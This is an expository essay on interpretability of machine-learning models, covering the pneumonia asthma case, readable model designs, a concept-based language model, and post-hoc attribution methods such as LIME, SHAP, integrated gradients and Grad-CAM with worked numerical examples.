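In the mid-1990s, a research project tested several kinds of model for deciding whether to admit pneumonia patients to hospital or treat them at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.77. The score is how often a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. A less accurate program learned if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

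The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the model was meant to help decide who needed hospital care, so a hospital that followed the rule could have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers knew ways to correct the networks, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. But they rejected the networks because they had no easy way to find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive extra care and so appear to be at low risk. The project chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma rule, but people could change the weight for asthma by hand.

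Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with their additive model and data on 14,199 patients. The asthma effect appeared again, this time in a graph. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps for the same reason. Researchers on the earlier project had not noticed either association. Another graph showed no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120, because hospital staff had entered normal rates as zero.

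An expert can remove the asthma rule by setting its term to zero or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. The training procedure makes each term average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions up or down.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the rule. The test patients had received the same extra care as the training patients, so the rule made the predictions more accurate. Deleting it should make the model safer while slightly lowering its test score.

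The repair still depends on judgement. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) also removes the asthma effect but calls this a conservative edit, since asthmatics may be at higher risk. The edit does not change the other terms, including the one for wheezing. If many wheezing patients were asthmatics who received intensive care, the wheezing curve could contain part of the same error.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a missing feature that is correlated with asthma and then retraining the model, which would probably then show that asthma increases risk. However, if that feature is the care each patient received, a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient does not know it yet.

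In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under the usual care. The graph lets people see the asthma effect, but they have to know about hospitals and the model's purpose to recognise it as an error.

### Readable last steps for images and text

A prototype network compares a new input with stored examples. An ordinary network first turns the image x into a list of numbers z(x), and then the model computes

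y = Σwⱼ·similarity(z(x), pⱼ)

where each pⱼ is a similar list of numbers for a stored example. Suppose an inspection network has two prototypes, a crack with weight 3 and a harmless scratch with weight −1. If a new X-ray of an aircraft part has a similarity of 0.9 to the crack and 0.2 to the scratch, its damage score is 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5. An inspector can look at the stored crack next to the new image.

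A concept bottleneck computes named concepts first and bases its answer on them:

x → c → y

For the X-ray, the concepts c might be "dark line", "longer than 2 mm" and "reaches the edge". Developers train the first step to match people's labels for each concept and the second to give the right answer. The second step is often a weighted sum, so an inspector who sees that the network got the length wrong can correct that concept and recalculate the answer. The main extra work is labelling, because somebody has to mark every concept in the training images.

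Self-explaining networks are more flexible. They compute y = Σθᵢ(x)·cᵢ(x), where a network recalculates the weights θ for each input. For example, the length of a line could count for more near a rivet hole. But an inspector sees only the weights for the current image, so a certifier has no general rule to check. Developers can penalise weights that change abruptly between similar images, so that the explanation for one image applies better to others like it.

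### Does readability cost accuracy?

Caruana and colleagues compared readable and unreadable models on the pneumonia data and on the larger task of predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. A random forest averages many decision trees, and boosting adds small trees one by one to correct earlier errors.

| Model | Readable terms | Pneumonia score | Readmission score |
|---|---|---|---|
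| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The differences on pneumonia are small. If the test patients died at the same rate as the rest, only about 470 of them died, and chance could shift each score by around 0.01. The table has no neural network, but the 1990s network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this dataset, which puts it roughly level with the best additive model. *GAM Changer* (2021) reports similar scores on the same patients: 0.853 for an additive model and 0.850 for XGBoost, a popular boosting program.

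In *GAM Changer*'s additive model, people over 100 had a lower predicted risk than people 20 years younger. XGBoost and the random forest had the same strange pattern, but it was harder to detect because those models are not readable.

The readmission model is much less readable than the pneumonia model because it has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients rather than going through every term. For one patient, all six were drugs, mostly for cancer, and together they multiplied the odds of readmission by about 4.7. A doctor can check that explanation, but a certifier would still have thousands of other terms to examine.

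Rudin, who wants readable models for all high-stakes decisions, has a general argument for expecting them to be accurate. It uses the Rashomon set, which is the collection of models whose error is at most a small amount ε above the lowest achievable:

{f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}

The Rashomon set is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, developers who look for a readable model in it have a good chance of finding one.

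This seems most plausible when the data are noisy. Whether someone dies of pneumonia depends on many factors that hospitals don't record, which limits the accuracy of every model, however complex. Clear photographs of traffic signs, by contrast, contain enough information for people to read them almost perfectly, so a complex model can gain a lot of accuracy by extracting more of that information than a simple one. Also, a large Rashomon set might consist entirely of slightly different black boxes.

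Large Rashomon sets also create a problem for explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models with almost the same accuracy assigned opposite effects to the same feature. A certifier can accept this because they are approving one particular model, but they have to read the model again after each retraining.

Readable models have usually lost more accuracy on images and text. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes nearly every input, so a separate curve for each pixel would be useless. In well-known early experiments on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, prototype networks and concept bottlenecks came within a few percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary networks. Birds are a favourable case, because birdwatchers already had names for the features that matter. The most ambitious test on text so far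 dates from 2026.

### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

In August 2026, Guide Labs, a company that builds intrinsically explainable models, described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model is trained to fill in blanked-out words, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).

To train it, the company first needed a list of concepts and a way to label text with them:

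1. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to passages from 6.6 million documents.
2. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones.
3. A language model named each remaining cluster, and the company merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts.
4. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts and labelled the training text, about 11 billion passages.

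A language model can give a meaningless cluster a convincing name, so Guide Labs tested the concepts on people. Nine participants saw only the most typical words for each concept in a sample of 100. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a blind test on 34 concepts, raters gave the language model's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

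Inside Steerling-8B, an ordinary network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, h. The concept layer splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The part k is a weighted sum of the named concepts. The part u is a weighted sum of 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns in order to capture information the named ones don't cover. The residual ε is whatever remains. The last step is linear, so the score for each possible next word splits into the same three parts. If "goal" scored 6.0, for example, 3.5 might come from named concepts such as football, 1.7 from unnamed ones and 0.8 from the residual. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at a time.

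Madsen, Ismail and colleagues measured how the layer affects error by training smaller models with and without it on the same data. Some were diffusion models, which fill in blanks as Steerling-8B does, and others were ordinary models that predict the next word. In both groups, the error fell steadily as computing power increased. The fitted trends imply that using ten times as much computing power lowers the error of next-word models by 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the reductions are 11% without the layer and 15% with it.

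The concept models thus did not fall further behind as they grew. However, they improved faster partly because the smallest ones were at a disadvantage, since the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Measures of how well the concepts worked also improved with more computing.

The computing budgets listed in the paper span a factor of only 17 for the plain models and 31 for the concept models, although the paper describes the tests as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more computing power than the largest test, so the company had to extrapolate to predict its error. The company's best forecast was 2.61, and the actual error was 2.72.

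Guide Labs then compared Steerling-8B with other companies' models of similar size. The two columns below show averages over different sets of benchmarks, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Base model | After training to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
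| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The company describes the base version of Steerling-8B as within about 10% of its peers on average, although the peers used 2 to 16 times more computing. The base model scores 11% below the peers' mean of 57.8 and 23% below the best of them. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B scores 26% below its peers' mean. All the peers date from 2023 to early 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of them.

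These scores do not show how much the concept layer reduces performance, because Steerling-8B also differs from its peers in other ways. Guide Labs blames some of the weakness on too little mathematics and code in the training data, and some on a training schedule that masked too many words. Measuring the layer's effect would take a second model without it, trained on the same data with the same computing power. The company trained such pairs only at smaller sizes.

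### What the exact sum leaves unexplained

Guide Labs correctly calls the split of each output exact, but the residual guarantees this by making up whatever the concepts don't account for. The number 7, for instance, can always be written as 3 for football, 1 for politics and 3 left over. The split is informative only if the model relies on the concepts, and the company used training to encourage this. In the later stages, for example, it randomly dropped the residual 30% of the time so that the model could not depend on it.

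In the base model, named and unnamed concepts together make up 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. This figure does not show how much of the total people can read, because it does not separate the two. When Guide Labs removed the residual from a smaller model, the share rose to 100% by definition, but accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from about 36% to 31%. The residual evidently contained useful information that the concepts did not, and the company kept it.

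The sum also covers only the late part of the calculation. It shows how much "football" added to the score for "goal", but not why the network classified the passage as being about football. That classification comes from the ordinary network underneath, which contains most of the model's parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues acknowledge this and "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable."

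One of the company's experiments shows why the difference matters. In the model, each concept has a detector that switches it on and a direction that determines its effect on the output. The company added a concept's direction to the network's internal numbers, which should have made the model write about that concept. In an early version, roughly a third of the concepts never switched on, no matter how much of the direction the company added. For those concepts, the detector and the direction did not match, although the sum was still exact. Extra training on such interventions improved the results.

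### When the readable part misleads

A concept's value can carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a concept bottleneck for chest X-rays gives "fluid in the lung" a value of 0.90 for obvious cases from one hospital and 0.91 for obvious cases from another. A doctor would read both as "yes", but the second step can use the difference to identify the hospital. If pneumonia is more common at one of them, as in the study of X-rays from several hospitals, the network can use the hospital as a spurious cue for pneumonia while the explanation shows only "fluid in the lung".

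Madsen, Ismail and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. The numerical explanation would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept's value, but the name "sports" would be incomplete.

Rounding every concept to yes or no may not stop leakage, because twenty concepts that are irrelevant to an image can still form over a million combinations, which the network could use as a code.

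A better precaution is to train the second step on people's concept labels instead of the network's own estimates, because the labels contain no hidden signal from the network. Guide Labs used the labels all the time at first and then less often. In a small test, it compared keeping the labels half the time with phasing them out early. Ordinary benchmark results were the same in both cases. But when a language model rated how well each concept's favoured words matched its name, the average score was about 3.7 out of 5 when the labels were kept and 2.6 when they were phased out. Concepts can therefore stop matching their names without any change in benchmark results.

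Attention weights, which researchers often read as the importance of each word, can mislead in a different way. The network uses them as the αᵢ in a weighted sum Σαᵢ·hᵢ over the positions in a sentence, where each hᵢ may already combine the meanings of several words. In the phrase "not safe", for example, both positions could hold the same value, say 5 for "dangerous". Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would then give a total of 5, and swapping them would leave that total unchanged, even though a reader would now think "safe" mattered most instead of "not".

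Critics have found that they can often change a trained network's attention weights considerably with little effect on its answers. Defenders reply that the weights a network learned are not arbitrary just because others would have worked, and that more than one explanation can be valid. This defence may be enough for a developer looking for ideas, but a certifier needs to know whether a word mattered, and can test that more directly by removing the word and running the network again.

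Prototypes can mislead people when the network's measure of similarity differs from theirs. For example, a network compares two X-rays of cracks as lists of numbers, which may be close because the same machine took both pictures at the same brightness. An inspector who looks at the X-rays will naturally assume that the network matched the shapes of the cracks. The inspector can check this by changing the brightness and seeing whether the similarity changes.

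### Are most of these models only partly readable?

In their 2024 paper, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that intrinsic explainability has produced few successes, partly because many models combine a readable part with black boxes. Their examples include attention and modular networks. To answer a question about a text, a modular network might assemble the program "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". The program is readable, but each step is a separate neural network, and the one called "filter" may not do what its name suggests.

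They also complain that few companies have the expertise to design their own readable networks, so most must choose between simple, uncompetitive models and competitive, ready-made black boxes.

The first objection does not apply to points scores, rule lists or additive models on meaningful inputs, because they have no hidden step. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues accept that linear regression can count as intrinsically explainable. They praise companies that choose models for this reason, provided the companies also measure whether the explanations are faithful. The pneumonia results also contradict the claim that simple models cannot compete on tabular data.

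Supporters of intrinsic explainability answer the practical complaint by saying that industry's current practices should not determine what is acceptable. The complaint is even weaker in safety-critical work, because a company that already has to meet dozens of objectives for its aircraft software can probably afford to design a special network and label its concepts.

The objection still applies to images and text, but partial readability can be useful if someone measures it. Andreas Madsen, first author of the 2024 critique, also co-wrote the Steerling paper, which adopts one of the critique's proposals. Under this proposal, developers train the network on inputs with parts missing so that they can later test an explanation by removing the words it identifies as important. Without this training, the network might react to the gap itself, because its training inputs had none.

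Concepts also let a certifier check a model in parts. In the inspection example, the certifier can check the weighted sum by reading it, which leaves three detectors to test. For each detector, 3,000 correctly judged images would support a claim of at most one error in 1,000, by the rule from the section on testing. Testing every named concept in Steerling-8B this way would require about 100 million labelled examples and would still leave the unnamed concepts and the residual unchecked.

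## How do post-hoc methods produce an explanation?

Many networks have no readable part, and a certifier or customer usually cannot rebuild them but can still apply a separate method to the finished network. Most of these methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its share in the output. For an X-ray of an aircraft part, the method might credit a dark line in one corner with adding 2.1 to the damage score and the rest of the picture with adding 0.4.

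Calculating how much the dark line added to the score requires the score for the same X-ray without the line. No such X-ray exists, so someone has to choose what to put in the line's place. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from this choice.

### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It fits a surrogate, like the points score in the second chemical plant, but the surrogate only has to match the network close to one input. For an image, the steps are:

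1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, perhaps 5,000, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run every copy through the network and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Find the weighted sum of at most K patches that best matches the scores.

For text, words take the place of patches. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

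Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², where g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here f(z) is the network's score for copy z, and zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is grey. The attribution of patch i is wᵢ. The weight of a copy is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width the user chooses.

The width σ can decide the result. Suppose a network gives an image a runway score of 1 if either the painted markings or the edge lights are visible, and 0 if neither is. Each of these two patches can be visible or hidden, so there are four possible copies. If σ is very large, all four count equally, and LIME gives each patch 0.5. If σ is 0.5 and D² is the number of hidden patches, the copies closest to the original dominate, and each patch gets about 0.02. Both results describe the network correctly, because hiding one patch leaves the score at 1, while hiding both lowers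 it to 0.

LIME can expose a spurious cue. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted internet posts into Christianity and atheism, and was right on 94% of posts held back from training. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

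Some behaviour can't be explained because of how the user divides the input. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain because the tint covers the whole image. A network may also be so irregular near the input that no weighted sum fits it. Users can detect this by measuring how well g matches the scores of the copies. Because the copies are random, a second run may give different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that fitting introduces.

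### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time, in random order, and that each receives whatever the winnings rise by when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. For a network, the members are the input features and the winnings are the output:

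φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The value v(S) is the network's average output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The second is the change in the average output when feature i becomes known as well.

In the runway example, whichever patch comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each patch comes first half the time, so each gets 0.5.

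Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on these values and showed how it relates to LIME. With equal weights, LIME's model of the runway network has w₀ = 0.25, so its prediction for the full image is 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25, although the network's score is 1. Lundberg and Lee proved that the same kind of fit produces exact Shapley values if a copy with k of n patches visible has the weight

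π(z) = (n − 1)/[C(n, k)·k·(n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k patches from n. The weight is infinite when all the patches are visible or none is, which forces the fit to be exact there. In the example, w₀ becomes 0 and the total becomes 1.

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires v(S) for every set of features. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so SHAP programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them. Decision trees are an exception, because a faster exact method exists for them.

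### One model, two sets of Shapley values

Few models can run with an input missing, so calculating v(S) requires filling in the unknown features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to show how much the result depends on how this is done.

Suppose two sensors measure the pressure in one tank. Each reads 1 for high pressure and 0 for normal, the two readings always match, and both values are equally common. The alarm's output is f = x₁, where x₁ is the first sensor's reading, so it depends only on the first sensor. Both sensors now read 1, and the alarm sounds.

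The method can draw a missing reading either independently of the known one or conditionally on it. Because the sensors always agree, drawing it conditionally means copying the known reading.

| Known readings | Average output, drawn independently | Average output, drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| None, v(∅) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First sensor, v({1}) | 1 | 1 |
| Second sensor, v({2}) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both, v({1,2}) | 1 | 1 |

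Only the third row differs. When the second sensor reads 1, the first is 1 half the time if it is drawn independently and always 1 if it is drawn conditionally.

With two features there are two orders, each with probability ½:

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})]

Drawing independently gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

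Drawing conditionally gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

φ₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average of 0.5. The independent version shows which inputs the alarm uses, so its values of 0.5 and 0 are the right ones for an engineer deciding which sensor needs a backup. The conditional version shows how much each reading reveals about the output. Someone who can see only the second sensor knows for certain whether the alarm is sounding, so that sensor gets part of the 0.5 even though the alarm never uses it.

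Janzing and colleagues prefer the independent version because it treats the inputs as causes of the output. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but assumed independence to make the calculation practical, so their general-purpose program in effect calculates the independent version. Janzing and colleagues consider this approximation better than the definition itself.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that each version has a drawback. Drawing values independently means running the model on impossible inputs, such as one sensor at 1 and the other at 0. This is harmless for f = x₁, but a trained network may produce any output on inputs unlike its training data, and those outputs affect the attributions.

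Drawing conditionally requires a second model of how the features depend on one another. The result also depends on which features are listed. If only the first sensor is listed, its attribution is 0.5. Adding the second reduces it to 0.25, and adding a third identical sensor reduces it to about 0.17, although the alarm has not changed. The conditional version is still useful for detecting proxies, such as when a lender's model never receives an applicant's race but uses a postcode that reveals it.

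*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a third version, which uses knowledge of the causal relationships between features. A report that gives a feature's SHAP value is therefore incomplete unless it also states how the missing features were filled in.

### Gradients

Anyone with access to a network's weights can calculate its gradient. For each feature this is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. The six-line network had a gradient of 4 for its first pixel. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, and a saliency map displays these gradients as an image.

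The gradient describes only how the output changes very close to the input, where the output may be flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x seems irrelevant, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

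Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x, then multiplies by the distance that the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is how much the output rose. For a real network, a program approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the attributions roughly add up to the change in output, and using more points if they do not.

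In one reported case, the method exposed a design fault in a network that predicts how molecules behave. Several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, because the network's design treated atoms of the same type alike if they had the same number of each kind of bond.

The baseline represents the absence of a signal. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition, but this is a problem when black is the signal. For example, suppose a picture of a metal part has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The first pixel lies on a crack and the second on sound metal. The damage score is x₂ − x₁, so the picture with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 scores 1.

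With a black baseline, the crack pixel has the value 0 in both the baseline and the picture, so its attribution is (0 − 0)·(−1) = 0, however much the network depends on it. With a white baseline, its attribution is (0 − 1)·(−1) = 1.

| Baseline | Attribution of the crack | Attribution of the sound metal |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 1 | 0 |

Checking the total would not reveal the problem, because all three pairs of attributions add up to 1. All three baselines also have a damage score of 0, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

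*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, calls a black baseline almost always wrong for images and suggests a blurred or average image. However, a grey baseline gives no credit to pixels of that same grey. Averaging the results over many baselines, such as a sample of training images, makes this less likely but takes more computing.

### Grad-CAM

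Attributions for single pixels often look like scattered dots. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which produces a smooth heatmap instead. They designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector k produces a feature map Aₖ, a grid of numbers that shows where its pattern occurs.

Grad-CAM first calculates how much each feature map matters to the score y of a chosen answer, by averaging the gradient over all Z cells of the map:

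αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose one detector responds to painted stripes and has a weight of 0.5 for "runway", while another responds to water and has a weight of −0.25. A cell where the stripe detector reads 4 and the water detector reads 0 gets a heat of 2. A cell with the readings reversed totals −1, which the method sets to 0. The heatmap therefore shows evidence for the answer but none of the evidence against it. To see the evidence against "runway", a user has to make another map for a different answer.

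The user also chooses the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, whose detectors respond to whole parts of objects, and found that maps from earlier layers distinguish less well between answers. But the last layer's maps are coarse. In two of their networks, these maps had only 14 by 14 cells, so one cell could cover a hairline crack and much of the undamaged metal around it.

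Averaging the gradient can also remove a feature from the heatmap even though the score depends on it. If stripes in the lower half of the picture raise the runway score and stripes in the upper half lower it equally, the gradients of +1 and −1 average to 0, and the stripe detector disappears from the heatmap. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by leaving out the averaging.

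### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input instead of a list of shares. The search is for the input x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = the desired output

where d measures the size of the change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

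The choice of d determines which change counts as smallest. Suppose again that a drop of either 1.4 bar or 5 °C would have silenced the alarm in the second chemical plant. If d compares the raw numbers, the explanation is the drop in pressure, because 1.4 is less than 5. But suppose d divides each change by the amount that quantity typically varies, which is 0.5 bar for pressure and 10 °C for temperature. The pressure drop is then 2.8 times the typical variation and the temperature drop is half of it, so the explanation is the drop in temperature.

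The user must also decide which changes to allow. For images, the smallest change is often meaningless to people, like the single green pixel in the picture of the traffic light. That pixel is a correct counterfactual and shows that the network is fragile, but it doesn't tell a driver why the network normally recognises red lights. Developers can restrict the search to realistic images, but they then need a way to decide which images are realistic.

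### What the mathematics guarantees

Running the network on a counterfactual confirms that the output changes, but not that the change to the input is the smallest possible, because the search may have missed a smaller one. Ruling out a smaller change requires a proof of the kind that verifiers produce.

For feature attributions, the guarantees concern the numbers. The table covers three of them and assumes exact calculation, without sampling error.

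| Method | Shares add up to the change in output | Unused features get zero | Networks with identical outputs get identical shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | No | Not always | Yes |
| SHAP, drawn independently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SHAP, drawn conditionally | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | No | Not always | No |

Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the shares add up, missing features get nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The proof does not settle which method to use, because it starts from a given v(S), and the example of the two pressure sensors shows that v(S) is itself a choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations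 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and they supply new sets of conditions that only this method satisfies.

Methods with similar guarantees can still produce different explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values attribute 0.5 to each input, because raising either one alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective.

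### Why the shares do not predict the effect of a change

A developer who sees a large positive share for pressure will probably expect higher pressure to raise the output further, but the guarantee that the shares add up does not justify that expectation.

The model f(x) = 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) has a single input. Its output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and falls to 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the shares must add up to the change in output, which is 1, so x, the only feature, gets a share of 1. It gets the same share in the simpler model f(x) = x, even though raising x slightly above 1 lowers the output of the first model and raises the output of the second.

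A share of zero can also mislead. The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for which the grid test gave a wrong result in the section on proofs, is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, x gets a share of 0, even though lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would raise the output to 0.5.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this observation. The theorem applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method whose shares add up and which treats a sum of separate functions, one per feature, as separate problems. For any share and any behaviour near the input, the proof constructs a model that has both. Knowing only the share therefore does not guarantee doing better than random guessing at whether raising the feature will raise the output, or whether the feature matters near that input at all.

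The theorem assumes that the model can take sufficiently complicated shapes, as ordinary neural networks can, and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. It does not apply to linear models, where a feature's share is its weight times its distance from the average. Because the theorem describes the worst case, only experiments can show how often trained networks mislead people in this way. However, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even for one simple family of curves, the sign of the share gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

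Researchers studying the entry rules for clinical trials concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measured benefit to patients' survival. The mathematics of Shapley values does not support this inference.

The plain gradient lacks the guarantee that attributions add up, but it correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. An engineer who wants to know whether the alarm depends on pressure between 8 and 10 bar can try 200 pressures in that range with the other readings fixed. This is less elegant than a Shapley value, but it shows whether the alarm depends on pressure in that range, at least for those other readings.

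### The choices side by side

A manufacturer can try several baselines or widths and submit the most reassuring explanation, so a certifier needs to know which settings produced it and preferably agree on them in advance. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such details, including the baseline, how missing features were filled in and the number of samples. Some methods also require access to more than the model's outputs.

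| Method | Question answered | Required choices | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which weighted sum of parts best imitates the model near this input? | Parts, how to hide them, width σ, number of copies, limit K | Outputs |
| SHAP, drawn independently | How much does each input the model uses move the output from its average? | Features, reference data, number of samples | Outputs |
| SHAP, drawn conditionally | How much does learning each feature change the expected output? | Features, model of their dependence, number of samples | Outputs |
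| Gradient | How fast does the output change with a tiny change in each feature? | Which output to explain | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | How does the change from a baseline divide among the features? | Baseline, number of steps | Gradients |
| Grad-CAM | Which regions contain patterns that favour this answer? | Answer, layer | Internal layers and gradients |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that gives a different output? | Measure of size, permitted changes, desired output | Outputs; gradients speed up the search |

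## Are post-hoc explanations true to the model?

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a large network to compare a heatmap with, so they test explanation methods indirectly. They change the network, the input or the training data in a known way, then check whether the explanations respond as faithful ones would.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, block by block, starting from the output. This gradually erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that shows what it learned should change a great deal.

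Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions lost all relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird stayed visible in the heatmap. When the baseline is black, every background pixel in an image of a white digit on black gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, so the digit shows up in the heatmap of any network.

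In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The network could only memorise the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a neural network.

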